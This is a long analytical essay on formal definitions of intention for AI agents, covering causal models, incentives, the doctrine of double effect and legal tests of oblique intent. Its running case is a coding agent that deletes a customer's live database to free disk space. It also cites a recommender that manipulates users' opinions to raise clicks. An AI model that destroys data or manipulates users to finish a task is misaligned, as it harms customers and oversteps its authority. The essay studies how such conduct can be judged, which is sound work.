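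Waiting is as good as deleting only if both the loss and the script's inactivity are guaranteed. By the definition, the agent therefore intentionally causes the loss, although the records would have been lost either way. The proof wrongly assumes that guaranteeing the loss changes nothing. The theorem still holds, because the Halpern-Pearl definition allows S to be held at 0, which keeps the script inactive and makes the loss depend on the agent. But the decision is not a but-for cause here. The verdict is also sensible, because the agent wanted the records gone without the script running and could achieve this only by deleting them itself.

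Carey's thesis proposes a second test, which gives a different answer. It keeps the agent's actual policy, gives some variables the values they would have had under the alternative, and checks whether the policy then does no better than the alternative. If the agent deletes the records and the script runs anyway, the result is 5 − 1 − 3 = 1, which is less than the 2 from waiting. Keeping the script inactive was therefore a sufficient reason to delete the records, and their loss was not part of that reason. Carey calls this subtractive intent, and the original kind additive intent. The choice between them matters for an agent that destroys something to stop someone else from destroying it in a worse way.

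### What the arrows can rule out

Working out intentions in this way requires numbers that are rarely available for a real agent. The arrows of a diagram may be easier to establish, and they alone can settle some questions. Everitt and colleagues developed this approach for a related concept, the instrumental control incentive. There is such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π\*, some decision d makes

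EU(π\*; X as under d) ≠ EU(π\*),

where both sides take into account what the agent observes. On the left, X alone takes the value it would have had under d, while everything else follows from the agent's actual decision. In other words, the agent's utility depends on the influence it has over X.

In the original database story, the free space would be F = 0 if the agent waited. If the agent deletes but F is held at 0, the job fails and the agent has still spent the effort of deleting, so utility drops from 9 to −1. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the free space. It has no such incentive on the loss, because holding the loss at its value under waiting leaves utility at 9.

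Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Ward and colleagues prove the same rule for intention: if such a path exists, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the agent intend to affect X, and otherwise none does. To prove that the path is sufficient, they make each variable on it copy the one before, so that the agent's utility depends entirely on X.

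The path can be broken in two places. In the original database story, no arrow leads from the loss to the agent's utility. In the diagram that fits the PocketOS agent's own account, no path leads from the call to the live data. If the diagram is right, either gap rules out an intention to cause the loss.

A path does not establish intention. Suppose the designers penalise the loss of records by 4, so that

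U = 10J − 4L − A.

Deleting yields 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, and the agent still prefers it to waiting, which yields 0. A path now runs from the deletion through the loss to the agent's utility. The agent also has an instrumental control incentive, because its utility would rise from 5 to 9 if the records survived the deletion. But if the agent waited and lost the records anyway, it would get −4, so the loss was no reason to delete, and the agent would rather have avoided it.

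An investigator who treated the path as evidence of a bad intention would therefore suspect the agent whose designers had tried to protect the records. With a penalty of 12, the agent would get −3 by deleting, so it would wait instead. It would then be keeping the records intact intentionally, because it would go back to deleting if their survival were guaranteed.

Intention can also exist without an instrumental control incentive. Suppose clearing a cache would free the space with the same effort as deleting the database, so both policies are optimal. There is no instrumental control incentive on the removal of the database, because an agent that clears the cache gains nothing from that removal. But compared with an agent that waits, an agent that deletes the database removes it in order to free the space. This is possible because the incentive depends on what all optimal policies have in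 common, while intention depends on the policy the agent followed.

### Incentives that include side effects

Neither concept covers a harm that is purely a side effect, so Carey's thesis adds the impact incentive. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it away from its value under some baseline policy by more than a chosen amount in at least one context. The graphical rule is looser than the previous one because the variable and some utility node must both lie downstream of the decision, but no path needs to run from the variable to the utility node.

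If the baseline is to wait, the agent's diagram contains an impact incentive on the loss, because the optimal policy loses the records and waiting keeps them. The next table shows how the three concepts differ as the value of the loss changes. In the table, the agent is unaware of the script, and the reference set contains only waiting.

| Value of the loss to the agent | Utility of deleting | Impact incentive on the loss | Instrumental control incentive on the loss | Agent intends the loss |
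|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0 | 9 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Impact incentives depend on the baseline, just as harm depends on the default action. If the diagram includes the faulty script, the records are gone by morning under both policies, so there is no impact incentive on L.

The distinction affects how designers should respond. In one example, a system chooses posts to maximise clicks, but the posts also influence users' opinions, which affect what they click on. The system could get more clicks by making users more emotional if that made their clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. This removes the path from changed opinions to reward, so the system no longer has a reason to change users' opinions,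 though they may still change as a side effect.

Another remedy, an impact measure, penalises the system for changes from a baseline. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) says that an impact measure makes a system try to avoid change, while the changed reward only stops it from trying to cause change. Which is better depends on the harm. Removing a path can't protect the customer's records, because the original story has no path to remove. Only a penalty, or a rule against deleting, would give the agent a reason to leave them alone. The drawback of a penalty is that it gives the agent an interest in controlling the variable, even when other people have good reasons to change it.

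### What the diagram has to get right

Ward and colleagues' definition covers a single decision. Choosing a whole policy can count as one decision, but that doesn't show at which step of a long run the agent formed an intention. Carey illustrates the difficulty with a lock that opens if an agent sets two digits to 9 in turn. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit only if it set the first one correctly, because otherwise the lock stays shut whatever it does next. The incentive at one step therefore depends on what the agent does at the others. The graphical rule still works in one direction. If we treat all the other decisions as chance events, a missing path rules out an instrumental control incentive at the step in question.

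The verdict also depends on what the modeller treats as the agent. Carey, who credits the example to Paul Christiano, considers a program that learns to estimate the reward from each action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as an agent that pursues reward, the future state of its environment lies on a path from its decision to its utility. If we treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, its utility is the estimate itself, so the future state is a side effect and the instrumental control incentive disappears. The program and its effects on the world are the same in both diagrams, but a company accused of building a manipulative system would have a reason to prefer the second.

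Even an influence diagram with the right arrows doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. In the database example, the diagram is the same whether the agent values the loss at 0.5 or 5, but it intends the loss only in the second case.

The definition also assumes that the agent has a utility function and chooses actions that score well on it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a common justification for this assumption, which treats a system as pursuing a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behaviour. Its example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The paper argues that even if everyone agrees on what cheese is, the question of what counts as wanting it remains. The same question arises for a coding agent. "Finish the job" and "finish the job without losing data" may predict its behaviour equally well until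 the two goals conflict.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that work on rational agents has long treated intentions as persistent goals, and that a formal definition is still an open problem. Ward and colleagues object that such frameworks usually take intention as given instead of defining it, and are hard to combine with statistical learning. Their own definition avoids both problems, but applying it to a trained system requires finding out what diagram, if any, the system is using. They therefore also give a behavioural version, which replaces the agent's utilities with observations of how it responds when an outcome is guaranteed.

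## Why do these tests fail to separate some means from side effects?

If the diagram has the right variables and no path runs from a harm to the agent's utility, the agent did not intend the harm. But a modeller can often divide the same events into variables in more than one way, so a harm that is a side effect in one model can be a means in another. Philosophers ran into this problem in arguments over the doctrine of double effect, long before influence diagrams existed.

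### The doctrine of double effect

According to this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. In Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation, an action with a good and a bad effect is permissible if

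1. the action is not wrong in itself,
2. the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one,
3. the bad effect is not a means to the good one, and
4. the good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

The usual illustration compares two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. A tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will kill just as many civilians living nearby. The doctrine can permit only the tactical bomber's raid. The deaths are equally numerous and certain in both cases, so this difference depends entirely on whether they are a means or a side effect.

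The doctrine does not excuse every foreseen harm. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) describes merchants who sell cooking oil they know is poisonous, and gravediggers who hand out the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers aim at the deaths, but she considers both groups murderers, because earning a living can't justify killing people. Many supporters of the doctrine also require the agent to keep the side effects as small as possible. The database agent would fail this requirement if it could have moved the records to another disk.

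### The man on the loop

Foot's paper also introduced the runaway trolley, whose driver can steer it away from five people and towards one. In the version where a bystander can divert the trolley by pulling a lever, the one man's death is a side effect, because the five would be safe even if he survived. Judith Jarvis Thomson later added a loop, so that the side track rejoins the main track ahead of the five and the trolley would still reach them unless hitting the man stopped it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people typically find pulling the lever less permissible in this version.

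Their model has a variable for whether the trolley hits the man (H), one for whether he dies (D) and one for whether the trolley stops in time (T). If A = 1 means that the bystander pulls the lever, the equations are

H = A, D = H, T = H.

Suppose that saving the five adds 5 to her utility, the man's death subtracts 1 and the effort of pulling the lever subtracts 0.1, so that U = 5T − D − 0.1A. Pulling the lever then gives her a utility of 3.9.

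| Guaranteed if she doesn't pull the lever | Utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The trolley hits the man | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| The man dies | −1 |
| The trolley stops | 5 |

She would have no reason to pull the lever if the trolley were guaranteed to hit the man or guaranteed to stop, but she would still have a reason if only his death were guaranteed. Adding his death to either of the other outcomes gives a set that isn't minimal. By the counterfactual test, she therefore intended the trolley to hit the man but did not intend him to die.

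Now suppose the modeller uses a single variable, D, for the man being hit and killed, with T = D. If D is guaranteed, not pulling the lever yields 5 − 1 = 4, which is more than 3.9, so she intended his death.

The models differ because only the one with separate variables can represent a man who dies of a heart attack while the trolley rolls on. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept both verdicts and conclude that intention depends on the model. They consider the single variable appropriate if the bystander can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

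A death that the agent wants for its own sake still counts as intended when the stop and the death are separate variables. Suppose the man is about to blow up ten people, so his death is worth 10 to the bystander. As with the agent that gained 5 from the loss of the records, neither guarantee is then enough alone, so she intended both the stop and the death. The problem arises only with harms that the agent doesn't want but that come with something it uses.

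### Two models of the deleted database

In the original model, separate arrows run from the deletion to the free space and to the lost records. A more detailed model adds a variable G, which is 1 if the database is gone from the disk. In the agent's diagram, which has no faulty script, the equations become

G = A, F = G, J = F, L = G.

Another modeller might say that the database simply is the customer's records, and use L for both:

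L = A, F = L, J = F.

The agent's utility is still U = 10J − A, so deleting yields 9 in both models.

| Guaranteed if the agent waits | G and L separate | L only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The database is gone | 10 | (no such variable) |
| The records are lost | 0 | 10 |

In the model with two variables, the agent intended to remove the database and the loss of the records was a side effect, but in the model with one variable, the agent intended the loss itself. Yet both models include the same events that night and the same expectation by the agent of what would happen if it waited.

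Penalising the agent for the loss doesn't settle whether it intended the loss. With a penalty of 4, deleting yields 5. In the model with one variable, waiting with the loss guaranteed yields 10 − 4 = 6, which is higher than 5, so the agent still counts as having intended the loss, although it disliked it. This is coherent because, as Foot points out, people can intend a means they regret. But in the model with two variables, the loss still counts as a side effect.

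The graphical rule for intention has the same weakness. The diagram has a path from the deletion through the loss to the agent's utility when it uses one variable, but not when it uses two. A company could therefore clear its agent of a possible bad intention by adding a variable to the diagram, without changing the agent.

Including the extra variable is reasonable, because if the customer had kept a copy elsewhere, her records would have survived the removal of the database and the agent would have been just as satisfied. But she had no copy, and the agent expected that deleting the database would destroy the records. Saying that it aimed only to remove the database and merely foresaw the loss of the records sounds like an evasion.

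### The closeness problem

Foot describes a similar evasion. A fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers while the water rises behind him. The explorers, who have a stick of dynamite, might argue that they intend only to blast him out of the cave, or to blow him into small pieces, and that his death is a foreseen consequence. Foot thinks supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject this argument but would struggle to say where the line is. She asks what the criterion of closeness is if anything very close to what an agent aims at counts as part of its aim.

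H. L. A. Hart had raised this problem with the case of a surgeon who crushes an unborn child's skull to save the mother. Strictly speaking, the child's death does nothing to save her, so it could be classed as a side effect. Foot replied that the crushing and the death are much too close for the doctrine of double effect to treat them differently. That is true, but it doesn't provide a criterion for when two events are too close.

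Jonathan Bennett extended the argument to the terror bomber. He argued that the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, as Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) report in *Quinn on Double Effect*. The plan would work equally well if the civilians miraculously came back to life afterwards. McMahan (1994) warns in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if it relies on such a narrow conception of an intended means.

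The counterfactual test has a partial answer to Bennett. Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, considers asking each bomber whether he would have been less likely to carry out the raid if he had believed that no civilians would die. The terror bomber should answer yes and the tactical bomber no, but the answers depend on what else we suppose each of them to believe:

- If nothing else changes, the terror bomber still expects the raid to lower morale, so both would fly.
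- If everything connected with the deaths changes too, the tactical bomber no longer expects to destroy the factory, because he thinks that is impossible without killing civilians. Neither would fly.

Bennett concludes that the question needs an interpretation in between, and an intervention provides one. Setting the deaths to 0 changes their effects, such as low morale, but not their causes or the other effects of those causes, such as the destroyed factory, so only the terror bomber would call off the raid.

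Whether the test also holds up against the argument about seeming dead depends on where the arrows go in the causal diagram. If the civilians seem dead because they are dead, the arrows run from the deaths through the appearance to morale. The deaths would then lower morale even without the raid, so the bomber intended them. If instead the blast leaves the bodies lying still, and this stillness separately leads to the appearance and to the deaths, the deaths are a side effect. The first diagram seems more natural, since people who die in a raid usually look dead because they are. The loop and the cave are harder cases because the useful effect in them does come from something that happens before the death.

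### Using people

Warren Quinn distinguished direct from indirect agency to try to avoid the question of whether the agent intended the harm itself. In direct agency, an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves its purpose, and they come to harm at least partly as a result. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) argues that direct agency is harder to justify because it also involves an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

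This handles the difficult cases well. The bystander on the loop uses the man to stop the trolley, and the explorers do something to the man in the cave in order to get out, so both cases are direct agency whether or not we separate the death from what caused it. The ordinary trolley case is not, because the man plays no part in saving the five. The database agent deletes the customer's database to free space, which leaves the customer worse off. This is direct agency in both models if using someone's property counts as involving that person.

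Fischer and colleagues object that the definition covers too much. In their example, Jack wants Sam out of the library so he can ask Mary for a date, and sends him to a coffeehouse by making up a story about live music. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack's act fits the definition because he deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes, violated his right not to be deceived, and thereby contributed to his death, but Jack was hardly aiming at evil.

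Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the aspect of the victim's involvement that was useful. Sam's absence from the library was useful to Jack, but the drive to the coffeehouse killed him. Fischer and colleagues point out that this reply would also clear the terror bomber, who only needed the civilians to seem dead. Quinn would again have to say how close the useful aspect and the harm must be.

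A simpler fix is to require that the agent foresaw the harm. This excludes Jack and still covers the database agent, the explorers and the bystander on the loop. It doesn't help with another of Fischer and colleagues' examples, a terror bomber who aims at a school and hits a hospital instead. She didn't deliberately involve the people in the hospital, so her agency counts as indirect, although her plan was as bad as any other terror bomber's. The test would be too lenient in the same way on an agent that meant to delete one customer's database but deleted another's.

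Quinn's version also treats some admirable acts as direct agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, using his own body to protect others. Quinn can accept this because he allows direct agency, but requires a greater benefit to justify it than he does for indirect agency.

### Which variables should the model have?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's remark about what the bystander can imagine suggests using the agent's own variables. This fits their definition, which already relies on the agent's beliefs and utilities. This approach works for a planning program with an explicit list of variables. But a language model can describe almost any distinction when asked, and its answer is poor evidence of what it distinguished when it acted. The approach also favours sophisticated agents, because if two bystanders pull the same lever,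 only the one who cannot imagine the man surviving would count as intending his death.

Another remedy is to merge effects that the agent can't separate. In the loop case, the bystander can't make the trolley hit the man without killing him, so the hit and the death become one variable and she counts as intending both. But in the ordinary trolley case, she also can't save the five without killing the one. If we merge those effects, guaranteeing the merged variable yields 5 − 1 = 4 without her pulling the lever, so she counts as intending the death there too. So does Bennett's tactical bomber, who can't destroy the factory without killing civilians.

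We could avoid this by merging only effects that nobody could separate in any circumstances. The death in the ordinary trolley case would then remain a side effect, because the side track might have been empty. But the customer might also have had a copy, so the loss of her records would become a side effect again. A rule based on whether the agent itself could separate the effects has the further drawback that an agent that could have copied the records first, but didn't bother, would count as not intending the loss, while an agent with no means of copying them would count as intending it.

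Foot instead stopped relying on the line between intended and foreseen harm. She proposed that a duty not to injure people usually outweighs a duty to help them. The tram driver must injure either five people or one, so he should injure the one. A judge who frames an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot injures one person to help others, which is much harder to justify. By this standard, the database agent should not destroy a customer's records to finish a job, and nobody has to decide whether it intended the loss.

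This is probably the best rule for deciding what an agent may do, but it doesn't replace an account of intention. It can't distinguish an agent that deletes records out of spite from one that deletes them to free up space. Foot herself thinks that aims sometimes matter, as when someone lets a beggar starve because researchers need bodies.

An investigator can still report that the agent intended to remove the database and knew that the customer would lose her records as a result, since this is true in both models. That may be enough, especially if the law treats an almost certain side effect as intended. If the verdict depends on whether G and L are separate, the investigator should say so and give a reason for the choice. Disapproval alone is a bad reason, but people can easily act on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research by Joshua Knobe shows that people are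 more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who disapproves of the deletion may therefore merge the variables without noticing that this decides whether the loss counts as intended.

### When minimality removes a goal

Separating variables can also reveal an intention that the test had missed. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a student counts as intending only her good grades, although she also wants the job they lead to. The database agent has the same problem if its designers reward it for free space as well as for finishing its task.

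Suppose the space is worth 5, so that U = 10J + 5F − A and deleting yields 14. Waiting yields 15 if the space is guaranteed, which is better than deleting, but only 10 if just the job is guaranteed. The set containing both therefore isn't minimal, so under this test the agent did not intend to finish the job, even though the job is worth twice as much to it as the space. The test gives the same result whenever the space is worth more than 1.

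The remedy is to add a variable for the reward, R = F, and to replace 5F with 5R in the utility.

| Guaranteed if the agent waits | Utility of waiting |
|---|---|
| The reward | 5 |
| The job | 10 |
| The reward and the job | 15 |

Neither is enough alone, so the agent intended both. For the student, the extra variable is her sense of accomplishment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say it plays the same role as the separate variable for the man's death on the loop. Each variable separates the means from something that comes with it.

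But separating the accomplishment from the grades adds the job to what the student intended, whereas separating the death from the hit removes the death from what the bystander intended. A modeller who always separates variables therefore gets the student right but excuses the bystander, while one who always merges them counts the death as intended but leaves out the student's job. Giving a separate variable to everything that affects the agent's utility solves the student's case, but it would also give one to the man's death, because the bystander's utility depends on it.

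### Acting because an effect will occur

The philosopher Frances Kamm distinguishes acting in order to produce an effect from acting because the effect will occur, so an agent can rely on an effect without aiming at it. In Kamm's view, the bystander diverts the trolley to get it away from the five. It would come round the loop and kill them anyway if it didn't hit the man, so she diverts it only because it will hit him, not in order to hit him. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which allows an agent to use a harm as a means if the agent doesn't explicitly intend it.

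The counterfactual test can appear to draw this distinction. Let R now mean that the trolley turns away from the five. It then hits the man (H = R), and the five live only if it both turns away and hits him, so V = min(R, H). If R is guaranteed, H and V follow, and the bystander has no reason to pull the lever. If only H is guaranteed, the trolley still goes straight to the five unless she pulls it. The hit is not in any minimal set, so by this test she did not intend it, as Kamm would say.

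However, the test gives this answer for the wrong reason. Suppose an agent opens a connection to a server (R), which automatically copies a list of passwords (H). It can take over an account only if the connection is open and it has the passwords, so again V = min(R, H). This agent plainly wants the passwords to take over the account, but because the equations are the same, the test implies that it didn't intend to get them. If the modeller instead draws separate arrows from the agent's decision to R and H, neither is enough alone, and the test implies that the agent intended both. But the same change to the bystander's model implies that the bystander intended the hit.

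The test can't draw Kamm's distinction because neither kind of agent would have acted without the effect. The two might act differently, though, if the effect did not occur by itself. Foot observes that if the man on the side track escaped the tram, the driver would not get out and brain him with a crowbar. Suppose the man on the loop could step aside, and the bystander could push him back with an effort of 0.1. We would expect her to push if she acts in order to hit him, but she might refuse if she acts only because he is in the way.

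But an agent that maximises the utility given earlier would always push, because pushing saves five people and lowers utility by only 0.1 for the effort and 1 for the man's death. It would refuse only if the act of pushing itself carried a large penalty. Kamm's distinction therefore seems to apply only to agents that object to some actions regardless of their results, and a utility function that covers only outcomes can't represent such an objection.

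### Double effect as a rule for machines

Several researchers have turned the doctrine into rules that a program can check. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require that the action is not forbidden, that its net benefit exceeds a threshold, that the agent intends some good effect and no bad one, and that no bad effect is a means to a good one. They classify a harm as a side effect if the good effect would still occur without the people and objects involved in the harm, and as a means otherwise.

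Their program correctly allowed switching a trolley away from two people and towards one, and rejected pushing a man in front of it. Only the condition about means distinguished the two cases. In the loop case, their definition clearly counts the man's death as a means, because without him the trolley would reach the others. The answer is the same if the hit and the death are treated as separate events, because the man is involved in both.

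The cave case gives the opposite result. Without the fat man, the cave would be open and the explorers could walk out, so by this definition his death is not a means to their escape. Likewise, without the database, the disk would have enough space and the job would finish, so deleting it does not count as a means either. The definition therefore counts a harm as a means when the victim's presence helps the agent, but not when the victim is an obstacle. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition far from perfect.

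They also require the agent's intentions as an input, because they believe that an agent might not intend an unlikely outcome, however high its utility. This lets their system represent a harm that is a means but not intended, as Kamm's doctrine requires. But they accept that this method can't verify a system that reveals only its actions, since someone has to supply the intentions.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) reports an unexpected result from another set of double-effect rules. These rules use a causal agency model, which is a structural causal model that also includes utilities and what each action is meant to achieve. One rule is that nothing with a negative utility may be a but-for cause of something with a positive one. The developers applied the rules to a smart home with a fire at night, where people needed light to see their way out. Having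 the lights on had a utility of −1 because it used electricity, and the people's safety had a utility of 10. The system would not evacuate the home, because the lights were a bad effect and also a means to the people's safety.

Dennis and Fisher say that the developers couldn't agree on a solution, but now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate effect of the lights' being on. The lights themselves would then have no negative utility, so the home could evacuate. This is sensible for the lights, but the same change would permit pulling the lever in the loop case. The rule forbids pulling it when the hit and the death are one variable, but if they are separate, with the hit given a utility of 0 and only the death counted as bad, then no bad effect causes the trolley to stop.

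Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, ask instead whether the agent uses a person. Their models record which events affect which people, and whether each effect is good or bad. On their narrower reading, an action treats someone as a means if it causes an event that affects that person and is a but-for cause of one of the agent's goals. The action is permissible only if everyone it treats as a means benefits from at least one goal and is harmed by none. The man is not a means in the ordinary trolley case, but he is in the loop case, because the hit affects him and stops the trolley. He gains nothing from the goal, so pulling the lever is impermissible.

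The table applies all four approaches to the loop and to the database model with separate variables.

| Approach | Loop, hit and death separate | Loop, one variable | Database, G and L separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Death is a side effect | Death is a means | Loss is a side effect |
| Double-effect rules in Dennis and Fisher | Death is a side effect | Death is a means | Loss is a side effect |
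| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Death is a means | Death is a means | Loss is a side effect |
| Lindner and Bentzen, narrower reading | Man is a means | Man is a means | Customer is a means, if removing the database affects her |

Lindner and Bentzen's rule comes closest to Quinn's idea and gives the most plausible verdicts here, but it can forbid harmless acts. Suppose the agent frees the space by removing malware from the customer's account. This helps her, but if her benefit is not one of the agent's goals, then under the rule the agent has used her merely as a means and acted wrongly. Quinn's requirement that the victim be harmed would prevent this result.

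The condition in the last cell of the table is also open to the closeness problem. A company could claim that removing the database did not affect the customer, and that only the loss of her records did. Hardly anyone would accept the corresponding claim about a man hit by a trolley, but it is more tempting for a database because a customer with a copy would not mind the removal. This customer had no copy, so anything done to the database also affected her.

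## Should a harm that was foreseen but not aimed at count as intended?

Whether the database agent intended the customer's loss depends on whether the modeller represents removing the database and losing the records separately. But in both models, the agent was certain that the customer would lose her records. Criminal law grades fault by what a person aimed at, knew or should have known, and it sometimes treats a side effect as intended if the person knew it was almost certain.

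### Four levels of fault

Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted at least in part, distinguishes four levels of fault. The table gives each definition as Ashton quotes or summarises it in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, with a matching variant of the database story.

| Level | The person's state of mind about the result | Variant of the database story |
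|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is the person's conscious object | The agent gains 5 from the loss and deletes the database partly for that reason |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the act is practically certain to cause it | The agent gains nothing from the loss but is certain of it |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the customer has no other copy |
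| Negligence | The person may be unaware of the risk but should have been aware of it | The agent never considers whether anyone needs the database |

Recklessness also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation. No fixed probability of harm could replace this standard because, as Ashton points out, a 0.5% chance of killing someone is much worse than a 0.5% chance of breaking a window.

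An AI system is not a legal person and can't commit a crime, so the last column only shows which level a person would reach by doing the same thing. The PocketOS agent's own account fits either of the two lowest levels. If the agent realised that its guess about the staging environment might be wrong, a person who did the same would have been reckless. If the agent didn't consider that possibility, the person would have been negligent at most.

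A person's state of mind can decide which crime they have committed. In England, killing with direct intent is murder, while killing recklessly is usually manslaughter. Direct intent doesn't require a person to want the result for its own sake. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. Ashton (2022), in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, uses the term "omelette requirement" for the principle that anyone who intends an end also intends the steps necessary to reach it.

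### When knowledge counts as intention

Jeremy Bentham introduced the term "oblique intention" for results that a person foresees but does not seek. *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing* retells his example, in which the nobleman Walter Tyrrel kills King William II of England during a hunt. If Tyrrel shot at a stag and was convinced the king was safe, he killed the king unintentionally. If he shot only because he hated the king, he killed him with direct intention. If he aimed at the stag but knew the arrow was just as likely to kill the king, his intention was oblique.

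Modern courts require more than Bentham did. An arrow that is as likely to hit the king as the stag has at most an even chance of hitting the king, which today would suggest recklessness. English judges take their direction to juries from the murder case *R v Woollin*, which Ashton quotes. A jury may not find the necessary intention unless it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions, and that the defendant appreciated this. The direction does not require a jury to find intention whenever both conditions hold.

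The Model Penal Code has a similar standard, practical certainty, but classifies it as knowledge and keeps it separate from purpose. Under the Code, someone who destroyed records as the database agent did would have acted knowingly, and nobody would need to call the loss intended. The English rule extends the word "intention" to cover much the same state of mind.

A draft bill from the British Home Office words the rule differently, so that a person also intends a result if he knows it would occur in the ordinary course of events if he succeeded in some other purpose. This wording matters when success is unlikely.

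### The man who bombs his own plane

The standard example of oblique intent, which the Law Commission of England and Wales uses, is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He knows the passengers will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes, but he isn't trying to kill them.

In Ashton's version, the man owns the plane and can either plant the bomb or go shopping. The payout is worth 100 to him and shopping is worth 1. If the passengers' deaths lower his utility by 20 and the bomb is sure to work, planting it yields 100 − 20 = 80.

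| What happens anyway if he goes shopping | His utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The insurer pays | 100 + 1 = 101 |
| The plane explodes | 100 + 1 − 20 = 81 |
| The passengers die | 1 − 20 = −19 |

The bomber would have no reason to plant the bomb if the insurer were going to pay anyway, or if the plane were going to explode anyway, so he intended both the payout and the explosion under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. But he would still plant the bomb if only the deaths were going to happen anyway, so the deaths are a side effect. The result would be the same if the deaths lowered his utility by 98 units instead of 20.

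Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' test gives the same result, though it supposes that an outcome is impossible rather than guaranteed. The owner would still plant the bomb if the passengers could not die, but he would go shopping instead if the insurer could not pay, so the test counts the payout as intended and the deaths as unintended.

Ashton accepts this as an account of direct intent. But he argues that if the law recognized only direct intent, anyone accused of a crime could claim to have been aiming at something else.

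### Adding oblique intent to the counterfactual test

Ashton adds essentially the same rule to both accounts. Suppose an agent intends some outcome by doing *a*. It obliquely intends a separate outcome if, by its own probabilities, at least one of these conditions holds for a threshold C between 0 and 1:

- Pr(side effect if *a*) > C
- Pr(side effect if *a*, given that the intended outcome occurs) > C

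Neither condition mentions the agent's utilities. To apply the upper condition, an investigator needs to know only that the agent was aiming at something else and how likely it thought the harm was. This is an advantage with AI systems, because nobody can look up their utilities.

The lower condition matters when a plan is unlikely to succeed. Suppose the owner's bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, so the upper condition isn't met. But the insurer pays only if the plane explodes, and in that case the passengers are certain to die, so the lower condition is met. The draft bill would therefore cover this owner too, but the *Woollin* direction doesn't clearly cover him, because his act did not make death virtually certain.

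In the database story, the agent intended to free space and was certain that the customer would lose her records. Certainty is a probability of 1, which is above any threshold, so the agent obliquely intended the loss. This is true even if the model separates the removal of the database from the loss, so an investigator can avoid the closeness problem here where oblique intent is enough. If the agent had thought there was a 10% chance that the customer had a copy, the probability would be 0.9 and the verdict would depend on the threshold C. "Virtual certainty" suggests a high threshold, but the law gives no number.

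These conditions depend only on how likely an outcome is, not on whether the action contributes to it. They would count anything the agent was sure of as obliquely intended, including the next sunrise, if the model had a variable for it. Ashton finds it slightly strange that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. His companion paper avoids the problem by requiring that the action cause the side effect, either directly or together with the intended outcome.

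The causal requirement matters if the agent knows that the faulty script will run. The loss is then certain whatever the agent does, so if only probabilities counted, the agent would obliquely intend the loss even if it waited in order to save effort. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, deleting the records is an actual cause of the loss, as in the original story, but waiting is not, because once the script runs, the records are lost whether or not the agent deletes them too. So the agent obliquely intends the loss only if it deletes the records.

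### What a legal definition should require

From case law and legal writing, Ashton derives twelve requirements for definitions of intent suited to algorithms:

1. The agent is aware of the result, or could be.
2. It was free to act differently.
3. It acts, and does not merely wish.
4. A causal link connects its action with the result.
5. It foresees this link, which rules out freak accidents.
6. It need not think a directly intended result likely.
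7. If it intends an end, it also intends the necessary means.
8. It can obliquely intend a side effect that is extremely likely.
9. It intends the results of future actions only if it is committed to those actions.
10. Its own beliefs determine what it foresaw and what it thought it would cause.
11. It had the intention when it acted.
12. Its intention does not depend on success.

The counterfactual definitions satisfy many of these, but the plane example shows that they fail the eighth. The tenth and twelfth explain why a bomber who unknowingly buys a dud bomb from undercover police still has the intention. Under Britain's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can likewise be guilty of attempting an impossible crime. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that deletes a test copy of a database, convinced it is the live one, can obliquely intend the loss of live data even though none is lost.

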